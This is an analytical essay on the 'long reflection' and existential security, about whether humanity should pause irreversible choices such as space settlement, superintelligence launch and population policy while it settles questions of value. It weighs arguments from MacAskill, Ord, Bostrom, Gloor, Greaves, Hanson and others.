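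*For A Deep Reflection* also argues that anyone who doubts that more reflection would improve big decisions should probably want less of it than there is now, because people are unlikely to be doing exactly the right amount already. Few would accept that conclusion. The argument is more persuasive for a few more years of reflection than for 10,000, because someone could believe that people reflect too little now but that a century would be enough.

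The essay also argues that reflection would be useful even if morality were not objective. Someone who wanted to make the universe as beautiful as possible would do better by thinking carefully about how to do it, even if beauty is subjective. If morality were not objective, the 60 percent in the example above would be the chance that people would endorse settlement after reflecting. Whether different people would come to endorse the same things is a separate question.

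### Whether anyone would be able to use the option

MacAskill uses moral option value to argue for both the long reflection and preventing extinction. If humanity survives the next few centuries, later generations can decide what to do with the future, whereas extinction would leave no one to decide. Gloor (2018), in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, argues that this reasoning gives option value too much weight.

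Lukas Gloor's essay is about downside-focused views, which in practice give priority to preventing very bad futures over creating very good ones. People who hold them worry that settling space could multiply suffering enormously. Upside-focused views give priority to creating very good futures, so on these views extinction would be a vast loss. Some people had argued that anyone who gave upside-focused views even a 1 to 20 percent probability should make preventing extinction a top priority. They reasoned that if a downside-focused view turned out to be right, wise descendants could decide not to settle space. Gloor calls this the naive argument from option value.

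The earlier numbers show why the argument is tempting. Suppose settlement is worth +100 on the upside-focused view and −100 on the downside-focused view, but the upside-focused view now has a probability of only 10 percent. If descendants always discovered which view was true and acted on it, they would settle only if the upside-focused view were true. Survival would then be worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0 = 10, compared with 0 for extinction. It would be better than extinction as long as the upside-focused view had any chance of being true.

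If there is only a 50 percent chance that careful people will control the decision, and otherwise somebody will settle space regardless, the expected value of survival becomes 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = −35. All the expected harm comes from futures in which nobody uses the option. Gloor objects that the naive argument protects against suffering "in precisely the one instance where it is least needed", when careful and compassionate people are already in charge. He expects most future suffering to come from accidents and from people or AI systems that do not care about it.

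Oswald-Drummond (2023) makes the same objection in *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*. People in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the will to stop and reflect, because if they had both, their future probably wouldn't be so terrible. Oswald-Drummond also quotes Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz, who add that people with good enough values to give up settling space for moral reasons would probably have settled it fairly humanely anyway. That option would then prevent less harm than it seems to, even if people were willing to use it.

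The objection is stronger the more weight someone gives to downside-focused views. With the 10 percent probability above, survival has positive expected value only if the chance of careless control is below about 11 percent. If the two views are equally likely, the expected value is positive unless careless control is certain. Gloor accepts that option value becomes highly relevant once upside-focused views are reasonably likely.

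He also lists some benefits that remain despite his criticism. A reflective society could still reduce whatever risk of suffering remained. It would know more about the world, and might discover suffering that only a civilization able to travel through space could prevent. If people came to hold upside-focused views after long reflection, that might itself be a sign that the future was going well by those views' standards. Neither Gloor nor Oswald-Drummond recommends extinction. Oswald-Drummond wants people to put some effort into making the future better if humanity survives.

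The objection weakens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for reflecting before settling space. One reader complained that Oswald-Drummond's title hid this distinction, because people can increase option value in other ways. Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Oswald-Drummond also quotes, points out that if settlers left before people had reflected together, the distances between their civilizations would make it much harder to cooperate on reducing suffering or anything else, which is a reason to reflect first. If careful people control the decision, they can still gain a great deal by waiting. But keeping humanity alive does not put careful people in control, so anyone who relies on option value also has to work on who will decide.

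Another reader doubted that even a reflective human society would choose well. Many people value retribution or would accept enormous suffering in exchange for enormous benefits, and long reflection might not change their minds. This reader wrote that option value is most reassuring to people who will make the later choice themselves, and that a person with unusual values has less reason to trust humanity with it.

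Gloor suggests a different reason to value reflection, based on cooperation. Suppose people who think hard about population ethics tend to end up with one of a few positions. They could agree to support projects that are good according to all the common positions, weighting each position by how many people would adopt it after long reflection. People unsure where they would end up would have little reason to seize an advantage for one side. This argument requires that people can roughly predict what reflection would lead them to believe, but not that a wise society will be in charge later.

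### What waiting costs the future

Waiting also closes some options, because the universe is expanding and galaxies continually move out of humanity's reach. In *The Precipice*, Ord concludes that this does not call for a desperate rush to develop intergalactic travel, since the relative loss each year is only "about one part in five billion". At that rate, humanity would lose 0.0002 percent of the reachable universe by waiting 10,000 years, and about 0.02 percent by waiting a million.

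*Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, makes the best-known argument about this cost. It argues that an advanced civilization could support so many happy lives across the universe that every second of delay loses a vast number of them. Bostrom still concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay loses only a small fraction of the possible lives, whereas an existential catastrophe could lose nearly all of them. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figure implies an even longer delay, because losing 1 percent of the reachable universe would take about 50 million years.

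When Lucas Perry asked whether astronomical waste should limit the length of the reflection, MacAskill said that it had influenced his view. He thinks a million years is very little time compared with the hundred trillion years before the stars burn out. If humanity's future lasted only a billion years, a 10,000-year wait would take up one part in 100,000 of it. That would be five times the loss from cosmic expansion, but both losses are tiny.

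The expected loss from a catastrophe during the wait is usually much larger than the loss from cosmic expansion. The table compares the two, assuming that the risk of catastrophe stays constant.

| Length of wait | Reachable universe lost | Chance of catastrophe at one in a million per century | Chance of catastrophe at 1% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.000002% | 0.0001% | 1% |
| 10,000 years | 0.0002% | 0.01% | 63% |
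| 1 million years | 0.02% | 1% | nearly 100% |

If existential risk is 1 percent per century, humanity has a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000 years of reflection. To make up for that risk, the future people chose at the end would have to be about 2.7 times as good as the one they could have had at the start. If the risk is one in a million per century, the chosen future would have to be only about 0.01 percent better. The argument that delay loses little therefore works only for a society that is already very safe.

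These comparisons treat all of the risk as a result of waiting, but waiting adds only the risk that people could have avoided by acting sooner. If a society faces a risk of one in a million per century while it reflects, and would have faced 0.4 in a million if it had settled other stars, waiting adds 0.6 in a million per century, or about 0.006 percent over 10,000 years. If settlement would not have made people any safer, waiting adds no risk, however dangerous the period is.

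*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) distinguishes transition risk, which comes from taking an irreversible step, from state risk, which continues from year to year. In the model, this step is launching a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans. Waiting exposes people to more state risk, but it can reduce transition risk if they use the time well. They should keep waiting as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a successful launch proportionally more than a year of background danger lowers the chance of surviving until then. Binder was surprised by how easily a launch risk of a few percent could turn out to be a rational gamble.

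The same reasoning applies to moral mistakes. If a civilization has a 5 percent chance of making a ruinous choice about its future, postponing the choice does not add another 5 percent. If 10,000 years of reflection cut the chance to 4 percent, the gain would be 5,000 times the loss from delaying cosmic expansion and 100 times the loss from a background risk of one in a million per century. For a secure society, even a slight improvement in moral judgment would justify a very long delay, if every possible future person counts as much as someone alive today.

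### What waiting costs people now alive

Someone who cares only about people who already exist would reach a very different answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) adopts this perspective, which philosophers call person-affecting. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. He compares building one to risky surgery on a patient whose illness will otherwise be fatal. He prefers this to many writers' comparison with Russian roulette, which people can safely refuse to play.

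He begins by assuming that people now alive will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about 1,400 more years on average. Let x be the probability that launching a superintelligence immediately kills everyone. Launching it increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

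People could also wait for the technology to become safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. Let p₀ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and r the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces that chance. In Bostrom's basic model, the launch date that gives people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)],

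or today, if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, people should wait about nine years. If it halves each year, they should wait about four, because the work is soon done. If it falls by only 1 percent of its level each year, they should launch immediately, because waiting achieves too little. The longest delays come when the starting risk is very high and safety improves fairly slowly.

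In this model, when a launch is already fairly safe, people lose about 2.4 percent of their expected future by waiting a year, so cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of only about five months. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated that the same cut would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. The two results are consistent, because Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live, while this model counts only people who could die during the delay. From the person-affecting perspective, a 10,000-year wait is hardly worse than a 150-year wait, since everyone now alive would be dead in either case.

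Bostrom's more detailed models change the recommended delay, but in most cases they don't make it long. If people value each extra year of life less as their lives get longer, they should be more cautious. If life after a successful launch is much better as well as longer, they should usually launch sooner. People who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would also favour launching early. Some of the models discount future benefits by 3 percent a year. At that rate, a benefit 1,000 years away counts for less than a trillionth of its value today, so someone who applied it would see almost no point in a long reflection.

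These models all concern the launch of superintelligence, but the long reflection would also postpone later choices. Someone could accept Bostrom's timing for the launch and still support a long reflection afterwards, before people settle space. MacAskill's early account allows for this order, and if people had also cured ageing by then, those alive today could take part. Bostrom finds that if death rates fall before the launch, a longer wait becomes acceptable, and that with a low discount rate people might wait a very long time for AI to become safe.

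The harm from waiting is harder to avoid on Ord's account, because he would postpone major changes to the human condition, and a life expectancy of 1,400 years would surely count as one. People could reasonably treat a cure for ageing like the eradication of a disease and allow it early, but they would have to make that decision before the reflection finished. If they postponed the cure for 10,000 years and the number of deaths per year stayed at its present level, 620 billion people would die in the meantime.

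Bostrom does not present the 97 percent figure as an acceptable risk, and he says the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. He summarizes his practical view as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards superintelligence and then being ready to pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Researchers could learn most at that stage because they would have the actual system to study.

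The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly supporting a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, is one of the existing people whose interests the paper is supposed to represent. Replying to criticism on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom said that he would not argue that the person-affecting perspective is correct. He thinks it might be one voice in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which different moral views bargain over what to do. In his preface to the forum version of the paper, he wrote that he had also planned to analyse what timing would minimize existential risk, but had set that analysis aside and might never return to it.

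Someone who gives weight to both perspectives has no easy way to combine them. If they add up lives, possible future people outnumber the living so heavily that the person-affecting perspective hardly matters. If they give each perspective a fixed share of influence, the interests of people alive today may justify speeding up cures even at some risk to the future. Choosing between these methods is part of the unsolved problem of comparing moral theories that have no common scale.

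### How long the reflection would have to be

A shorter reflection would reduce all these costs. The thousands or millions of years in the early proposals are best understood as a delay people should accept if necessary. *For A Deep Reflection* says Ord has explained that he did not intend an exact proposal. It calls freezing progress for 1,000 years while people think untenable, and predicts that AI will make such a freeze unnecessary. With AI systems doing the intellectual work, a "deep reflection" lasting a few years might achieve more than 1,000 years of human thought. Aldred's reading list mentions unpublished discussions in which people seriously consider a reflection of only a few weeks.

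If ten billion people debated for 10,000 years, as MacAskill first imagined, they would spend 100 trillion person-years on it. A trillion artificial minds, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, could do the same amount of thinking in ten years. But thinking time may be a poor measure of moral progress. If the minds were all copies of one system, they might all make the same mistake.

A reader of the essay doubted that AI systems would ever reason as generally and creatively as people, and so expected reflection to happen at human speed. Given how much AI has improved since 2023, which the essay also points out, this doubt is a weak basis for planning on thousands of years of reflection. The time humans need is a more lasting constraint. MacAskill wanted AI systems to supply arguments and people to judge them, at least at first. Those people would have to understand the arguments, discuss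 them and sometimes abandon lifelong beliefs. AI could help with much of this, but a society that kept human judges could not reflect as fast as its AI systems could.

People could remove this limit by letting the AI systems judge as well. MacAskill warned against this in 2018, calling it reckless to tell an AI, "Figure out what's right and then do that." The AI would then act irreversibly on its answer before anyone had a chance to reject it. In one example from Gloor, people might give a powerful AI a definition of suffering that leaves out insect-like digital minds, when later reflection might have led them to care about such minds. He thinks early AI designs, which may be flawed, should not try to specify human values completely.

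*For A Deep Reflection* supports relying more on AI judgment. It argues that humans are unlikely to be the best possible decision-makers and recommends waiting for a better one before making decisions of cosmic importance. MacAskill could agree with much of this, since he allowed for a gradual transfer of moral judgment to AI. But it is hard to know when an AI has become the better judge. People can check its weather forecasts against the weather, but they have no similar check for its conclusions about population ethics. They could examine its arguments and see whether independently built systems agreed, although all the systems might have learned the same errors from human writing.

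A gradual transfer would at least give people time to notice such errors and take decisions back. It would also make the reflection longer, but a secure society could safely take the extra time. By Ord's figure, waiting another 1,000 years would shrink the reachable universe by one part in five million.

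## Whether making civilization safe already settles questions of value

Ord's strategy postpones questions of value until civilization is safe. Critics reply that people would have to answer many of these questions in order to become safe, which makes the plan circular. Their argument has three premises:

1. People should reach existential security before they begin the long reflection.
2. They cannot reach it without making some large choices that they could not undo.
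3. To make those choices well, they would need answers that the reflection was supposed to supply.

If all three premises are true, a society must either make the choices without the answers or delay becoming secure and stay at risk. But the plan is circular only if becoming secure requires the same answers that reflection is meant to provide. A patient can decide to have an infection treated without knowing what to do with the rest of her life, and a society might likewise know how to avoid ruin without knowing which future is best. Critics argue that security requires more knowledge than this, because people need a view of what is good to define safety, choose how to reach it, and decide whom it should protect.

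### What counts as safe

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argue in *Democratising Risk* that nobody can identify threats to humanity's potential without first saying what that potential is. But Ord would have people work this out only during the reflection. Calling a lasting society a "dystopia" raises the same problem, because it requires saying what is bad about that society. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality may not find a long future without industry abhorrent, and that Ord does not explain why farming, cities or writing would bring humanity closer to its potential.

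Bostrom is more open about the values in his definition. He counts it as an existential catastrophe if humanity permanently fails to reach technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. People who lived sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technical progress would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp expect few people to agree, but they see an advantage in Bostrom's openness because it lets readers see his values and reject them. They think Ord's more neutral wording hides similar values.

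Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares the possible definitions. The only one that avoids value judgments is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. Greaves considers it too narrow, because it leaves out a permanent worldwide dictatorship and a nuclear war after which a few survivors live at subsistence level for good. The natural way to include such cases is to use extinction as a benchmark and count any event that is about as bad, or worse. Let V be the value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. In one version, C is an existential catastrophe if

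E[V] − E[V | C] > α × (E[V] − E[V | X]),

where E[V] is the expected value of the future, E[V | C] is its expected value given that C happens, and α is a large fraction such as 0.5 or 0.9. If the future has an expected value of 100, extinction is worth 0 and α is 0.5, an event is an existential catastrophe if it lowers the expected value by more than 50.

Greaves points out that this benchmark works only if extinction would be extremely bad. Totalism usually implies that it would be, but a downside-focused view may not. Some people also think that humans harm other animals so much that early extinction would be better on balance. Suppose someone with such a view expects the future to be worth −30. The right-hand side of the formula is then 0.5 × (−30 − 0) = −15. Extinction would not count as a catastrophe, because −30 − 0 = −30, which is less than −15. But the formula would classify an improvement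 in expected value from −30 to −20 as a catastrophe, because −30 − (−20) = −10, which is greater than −15. Greaves concludes that people with such views need a different benchmark, and that its details would depend on why they do not think extinction is very bad.

Someone with a downside-focused view might call a society secure when the chance of enormous suffering is low and stays low. The table shows how this standard could differ from an upside-focused one.

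| Outcome | Upside-focused view | Downside-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | Catastrophe | Probably not a catastrophe |
| A small population lives well on Earth but never advances | Catastrophe, because nearly all possible value is lost | Safe |
| Happy people fill the galaxy, with a small share living in misery | Success | Possible catastrophe |
| A permanent dictatorship makes most people suffer | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

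The two views may also disagree about harm that ends. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates and tortures more people this century than are expected to live after 2200, then dies, and life returns to normal. Ord and Bostrom both require an existential catastrophe to be permanent, so their definitions would exclude this case. Greaves sees some reason for the requirement, since the case is unrealistic and the dangers that worry people would do lasting damage. But someone mainly concerned with preventing suffering would hardly call a society safe if this could happen there.

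Cremer and Kemp concede that there are some futures almost nobody wants, such as a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove many options that could be good. They suggest listing the dystopias that most moral theories reject, which would be easier than agreeing on humanity's potential. A society could use such a list to start reducing risk, but it would have more trouble deciding when it had finished. Suppose it has a 2 percent chance of going extinct and a 30 percent chance of staying on Earth for good with modest technology. Its total existential risk is 32 percent if permanent stagnation is a catastrophe and 2 percent if it is not. People who disagreed about stagnation would therefore disagree about whether humanity was safe enough to begin the reflection.

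### The choices needed to become safe

In 2020 Stocker questioned whether people could remove the risks of existential catastrophe and extreme suffering before making the major decisions that reflection was meant to guide. The EA Forum Wiki cites his critique and one other for the objection that security requires irreversible decisions about global governance, space settlement and human enhancement. The entry adds that if people cannot reduce existential risk without giving up some moral option value, it may make no sense to divide humanity's strategy into two stages and put one first.

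Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of losing its future, and a permanent world government would cut this to 10 percent. The government would also close off some fraction, c, of the value that later generations could have achieved. If the future is worth 100 with every option open, its expected value is 50 without the government and 0.9 × (1 − c) × 100 with it. The government is worth having if c is less than about 44 percent. But people who disagree about what is valuable will also disagree about c. The government might destroy most of the future's value if the best futures contain many independent societies, but none of it if they require close coordination. A society could decide whether to form the government before reflecting only if c was below 44 percent on every plausible view, or above it on every one.

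Global government is the most convincing example of a choice people might have to make early. If small groups could build weapons that kill billions, states might have to create a worldwide authority to stop them. Bostrom's *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers universal surveillance and policing as protection against such dangers. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp comment that some people would find this solution appealing and others appalling. A world authority could also make moral views less diverse, even if it never abused its power. MacAskill compares the present to the Hundred Schools of Thought, a period in ancient China when many philosophies competed before the culture became more rigid. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, replies that this was also the Warring States period, and that the absence of an empire helps different values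 survive. He does not think war is necessary for this, but people who united the world for safety would need another way to sustain diversity.

Space settlement is a weaker example. Chris argues in *Security Among The Stars* that settling space could greatly increase security if people did it well. Ord has pointed out that it could also increase some risks, such as vacuum collapse, a hypothetical change in empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If each settled star system had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of causing one, a civilization with 100 billion systems would face a risk of nearly 10 percent per century. People do not yet know which effect would be larger, but they could wait to find out. They do not need to reach other stars to control nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, and they can reverse a decision to stay home in any later century.

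Human enhancement is harder to classify. MacAskill counted greater intelligence among the improvements that look good on almost any moral view, and people might need it to manage dangerous technology. But a society seeking safety might also want its members to be less aggressive or more obedient. People redesigned this way might reach different moral conclusions, so the enhancement could settle some of the reflection's questions in advance. A permanent ban would also imply a view about what is good, while a temporary one would leave the choice to later generations. *Democratising Risk* quotes Bostrom's suggestion that permanently ruling out any such transformation of human biology may itself be an existential catastrophe.

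This difference between acting and postponing considerably limits the objection. People can often preserve an option by waiting, so the second premise is true only if they cannot become secure by postponing every disputed step. AI is the hardest case, since Ord considers it the largest source of existential risk over the next century. *The Precipice* recommends research on making advanced AI safe, and Cremer and Kemp object that Ord does not recommend delaying or stopping its development instead. They think his advice assumes either that nobody can stop the technology or that people should build it as a means to other goals. People could lift a ban whenever they liked, but if they built a superintelligence with fixed goals, they might be unable to change those goals later. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model gives a reason to doubt that people could become secure by halting technology.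 If so, they would have to choose, before the reflection began, how to develop some dangerous technologies.

### Whose safety it is

Ord writes, "If we steer humanity to a place of safety ..." *Democratising Risk* asks who "we" are. People who hope to overcome human biological limits see slower technological progress as a danger, while others fear faster progress. Each group could sincerely claim to be steering humanity towards safety.

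The word "humanity" raises a related problem. Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry (2023) discuss it in *Existential security: Safeguarding humanity or globalising power?*, responding to Nathan Sears. In 2020 Sears proposed existential security as an alternative to national security and human security. He drew on securitization theory, which studies how leaders justify exceptional measures by presenting something valuable as threatened with destruction. They usually claim to be protecting the nation. Sears wanted to apply the same logic to humanity as a whole, and he thought it would work the same way.

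Hobson and Corry doubt this. They point out that people who claimed to speak for humanity or civilization have often excluded others, whom they called savages and treated as part of nature. Even a definition that includes everyone can hide that some people cause more of the danger while others are more exposed to it. Emergency powers are usually justified by threats, which are near and direct. Risks can be distant and uncertain, so emergency measures against them could spread without any obvious limit. In their view, whoever defines humanity and decides how to protect it gains power, which a dominant group could use to pursue its own interests in everyone's name.

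They describe a danger but do not show that every attempt to protect humanity would go this way. People could deflect an asteroid without first agreeing on what humanity is. The problem is more serious when a measure harms some people more than others. For example, if governments banned a technology that poor countries needed for cheap energy or medicine, they would have to decide how much poverty to accept for a given reduction in risk. People in rich countries might accept much more poverty than the people who would have to live with it.

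Scholars also disagree about whether "humanity" means biological human beings. Greaves notes that Ord uses the word as shorthand for something close to intelligent life that originated on Earth. Greaves argues that it need not be a catastrophe if another intelligent and sentient species, or an AI, replaced human beings. Even an AI without feelings might create many beings with good lives. Cremer and Kemp prefer to study threats to *Homo sapiens*, partly because researchers can ask existing humans what future they want. A society that accepted Greaves's view might allow human beings to die out under some conditions, which many people would consider the catastrophe that security was supposed to prevent.

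### How little a society could commit itself to

In 2018, MacAskill proposed committing only to things that look good on almost any moral view. This works when people agree on both what to avoid and how to avoid it. But they can agree that two outcomes are terrible and still disagree about a policy that makes one less likely and the other more likely. Suppose worldwide surveillance would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 5 percent but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 1 to 3 percent. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad would support the policy, because the total risk falls from 11 to 8 percent. Someone who thinks the dictatorship is more than two and a half times as bad would oppose it. *Democratising Risk* proposes that the public deliberate about such trade-offs. Public deliberation would make the choice more legitimate, but people would still have to choose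 before the long reflection.

People could also treat reversibility as a matter of degree. Greaves describes a global dictatorship that has about a 1 percent chance of losing power before humanity goes extinct. Its arrival would surely be a catastrophe, even though later generations might still undo it. By the same reasoning, a rule that later generations had a 99 percent chance of being able to repeal would destroy little option value. People can therefore ask how likely a measure is to become permanent and how much they would lose if it did. They could give emergency powers an expiry date, try a policy in one region first, and demand much stronger reasons for anything hard to undo.

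Such estimates could be badly wrong. In another of Greaves's cases, AI has made a dictatorship permanent, but only its inner circle knows this, and everyone else keeps hoping to overthrow it. Even an honest estimate may not hold for long. An institution with a 1 percent chance per century of entrenching itself beyond removal would have a 63 percent chance of doing so during a 10,000-year reflection. So a measure may be reversible enough for a short emergency but not for a reflection on MacAskill's original timescale.

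In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill accepts what he calls a paradox, that people would have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. The concession is narrow, since he wants to fix rules that stop any group from imposing its morality, as a constitution might forbid a majority to abolish elections. In a passage that Crooked Timber quotes, he says it would be better still to remove the risk of value lock-in altogether, and to do so transparently. If everyone knew that nobody could fix humanity's values for good, rivals would have less reason to neglect AI safety or use military force in a rush to do it first.

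These rules would still express values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson (2022) takes value lock-in to mean that the values controlling people's actions stop changing. By that definition, MacAskill's rules would lock in some values about how people may change their minds but leave their other values free to change. In the review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, Joshua Stein similarly writes that openness and flexibility are often controversial, and that future generations might come to regret an open society. Stein still considers an open society the most prudent way to respect their autonomy.

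Schliesser objects more strongly, accusing MacAskill in one of his Crooked Timber reviews of acting as humanity's legislator without anyone's consent. He also argues that preserving many values so that people can explore them is different from accepting that deep moral disagreement will last. Accepting this would mean tolerating people who are closed-minded or unwilling to take moral risks. These people might find MacAskill's goals repugnant and resist them; his example is human enhancement. In Part 3 of the series, he adds that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting lock-in resulted from conquest, and that MacAskill pays too little attention to the institutions that sustain diversity.

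Future people cannot consent to any policy, including doing nothing, so the objection about consent cannot by itself count against fixed rules. That objection is more serious for people alive now, who could be asked. The objection about disagreement is harder to answer, because rules that protect open inquiry burden some people more than others. A community that considers religious doubt a sin would have to live under a constitution designed to encourage doubt. The constitution could let such communities keep their own customs as long as members were free to leave. But children can hardly choose to leave if nobody teaches them that other ways of life exist, so people would have to decide early who controls education.

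### A population cap

Population is a good test because a society with a fixed amount of space cannot ignore it for 10,000 years. A population of ten billion would reach about 220 trillion in that time if it grew by 0.1 percent a year, and would fall to about 450,000 if it shrank at the same rate. A society that postponed settling other stars would therefore need births and deaths to balance almost exactly over the long run, whether by policy or by luck.

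People could not choose the right population limit without a view about population ethics, because no number would look best on almost every moral view. If everyone lived for 80 years, a constant population of ten billion would include 1.25 trillion lives over the 10,000 years, and a population of 20 billion would include twice as many. A totalist would count choosing the lower limit as a loss of 1.25 trillion good lives, but on a critical-level theory with a high threshold, that choice might be an improvement.

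Treating reversibility as a matter of degree helps more. Later generations could lift the cap and create far more people than it had prevented, so even a totalist could accept the loss as small compared with the gains of a better future. But lifting the cap later would not help a couple who had wanted a third child, or someone whose religion treats having children as a duty. People who care about those harms could not treat the cap as only a delay.

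In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that international law might have to prevent any single country from becoming too populous, so that no one culture could conquer the rest. This could conflict with free migration, which he values as evidence of which societies people prefer. The most attractive country might reach its population limit and have to turn people away, and migration would then no longer show where people wanted to live.

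A society without any limit would also favor some moral views over others. Suppose two groups of equal size hold different moral views and pass them on to all their children. If one group grew by 0.1 percent a year and the other stayed the same size, the first would make up 73 percent of the population after 1,000 years and more than 99.99 percent after 10,000. Its view would become dominant even if nobody had found a better argument for it. The society could give each moral view a fixed share of political influence, but that would protect the views that happened to exist at the start.

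### Votes for digital minds

Digital minds, which are minds that run on computers, might in some cases be conscious. If they existed, people would have to decide whether to let them take part in the reflection. Under MacAskill's 2018 proposal, AI systems would supply arguments while humans kept the final judgment, at least at first. Anyone who thinks a conscious AI has the same moral status as a person would see this as denying the vote to an entire class of people.

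But giving every digital mind a vote could settle the outcome just as surely. If a mind and its copies could each make one new copy a day, and every copy could vote, they would outvote ten billion humans in 34 days. The society could give all copies of one mind a single shared vote, but over the centuries the copies might become as different from each other as human siblings. Or it could limit copying, which would require deciding whether digital minds have a right to reproduce.

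Refusing digital minds the vote is easier to reverse than granting it, because the new voters could block any attempt to take it away. This is a reason to wait, but people have often used similar reasons to exclude women and the poor. If digital minds are conscious, waiting also means they may live for centuries under laws they had no part in making. A society could protect them from suffering and deletion while it debated their right to vote. It could do so without being sure they were conscious, because it would lose little by protecting machines that felt nothing, as long as there were not too many.

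The safest course might be to avoid creating large numbers of digital minds until people understood them better. Nearly everyone could accept that for a while, including a totalist who expected to create many more later. But AI systems may help people become secure, and many might already exist when the reflection starts. People would then have to decide whether these minds were part of the "humanity" that the reflection was meant to serve. They couldn't settle this by a vote, because deciding whether the digital minds could vote would already assume an answer.

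### Whether animal farming continues

Animal farming is the one case where people already follow the disputed practice. They kill roughly 80 billion land animals for food each year. If they continued at that rate for 10,000 years while they debated whether it was wrong, they would kill 800 trillion. On Ord's definition this would not be an existential catastrophe, since people could stop at any time, even though they could not undo what had happened to the animals.

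A ban would also take sides, because it would force the many people who see nothing wrong with eating meat to live by a moral view they reject. Without a ban, people who consider animal farming a grave wrong would have to live in a society that practised it on a vast scale. MacAskill's approach to moral uncertainty favours a ban if the possible wrong is serious enough. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that animals matter in the way critics of farming believe. If the harm to an animal, on the critics' view, is more than 10 times the benefit of eating it, the approach implies that people should stop. But anyone who decides this way has already accepted a disputed method for weighing moral views.

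Better technology might make most of this dispute unnecessary. MacAskill imagined that people would have far more advanced technology by the time the reflection began, and they might be able to produce cheap meat without animals. Almost every moral view could endorse that, whatever it implied about farming. Some people would still value raising animals as a way of life, and society could let them keep small herds in good conditions. This would also preserve the breeds and the skills in case later generations decided farming had been harmless.

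## Whether a long pause could last without tyranny, and whether it could end

Rules about births, digital minds or farming and the ban on irreversible steps would have to hold for as long as the reflection lasted. In October 2021 Robin Hanson argued that only a world government could keep such a ban in force for centuries, and that the people living under it might never give it up.

Hanson points out that people copy one another and plan around what they expect others to do, so many small local decisions push in the same direction. As more households bought cars, for example, shops and employers moved to places that only drivers could reach, which gave the remaining households a reason to buy cars too. Nobody decided to rebuild cities around cars, but after a few decades it would have cost an enormous amount to change them back. Hanson thinks changes like this, which are reversible in principle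 but hardly in practice, happen all the time.

He then compares two jobs for a global authority. To prevent nuclear war, asteroid strikes and pandemics, it has to stop a few exceptional events and can leave the rest of life alone. To prevent every change that would be too hard to reverse, it would have to spend centuries watching ordinary behaviour all over the world and interrupting trends while they were still small. This would take far stronger and more intrusive coordination, which Hanson thinks would really deserve the name "world government".

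Life under such an authority would also change what people want. If it allowed only the changes that philosophical discussion needed, people would grow up in a static world, get used to it, and often come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group that preferred the static world could block every proposal to end it, perhaps forever. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time while they think about an especially important decision.

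History supports his first step well. Whether that step leads to world government depends on how much the ban covers, and whether it leads to a permanent veto depends on the rule for ending the ban, so defenders of the long reflection can dispute both conclusions.

Stocker had raised a related objection in 2020, asking whether people could sustain the reflection for 10,000 years without harming individuals or the environment. Many groups would have to give up things they wanted soon for a conclusion they would not live to see, and he expected that only authoritarian institutions could stop them from acting in their own rational self-interest. The pressure to lift a ban would vary greatly between technologies. Banning treatments that let people live past 120 would set the authorities against almost everyone who was growing old, while far fewer people would be disappointed by a ban on sending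 ships to other galaxies, because the voyage would cost a fortune and bring its backers no benefit in their lifetimes.

### Collapse, oppression and a pause without end

A pause could go wrong in three ways. It could collapse if one group broke the ban and others followed for fear of being left behind. People would then make irreversible choices with whatever understanding they had reached so far. It could become oppressive if the authority enforced the ban by crushing anyone who opposed it. Or it could never end, even if nobody was cruel and most people were content.

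Oppression might be temporary. A tyranny that lasted 10,000 years and then fell would be an unprecedented horror, but it would not be an existential catastrophe by Ord's definition if humanity's potential survived intact.

A pause that could never end would be an existential catastrophe. Ord explains in *The Precipice* that losing humanity's potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and that civilization can survive intact in some of them. People would have begun the reflection to choose among all the futures open to them, but if they could never act on their choice, the only future left would be more waiting.

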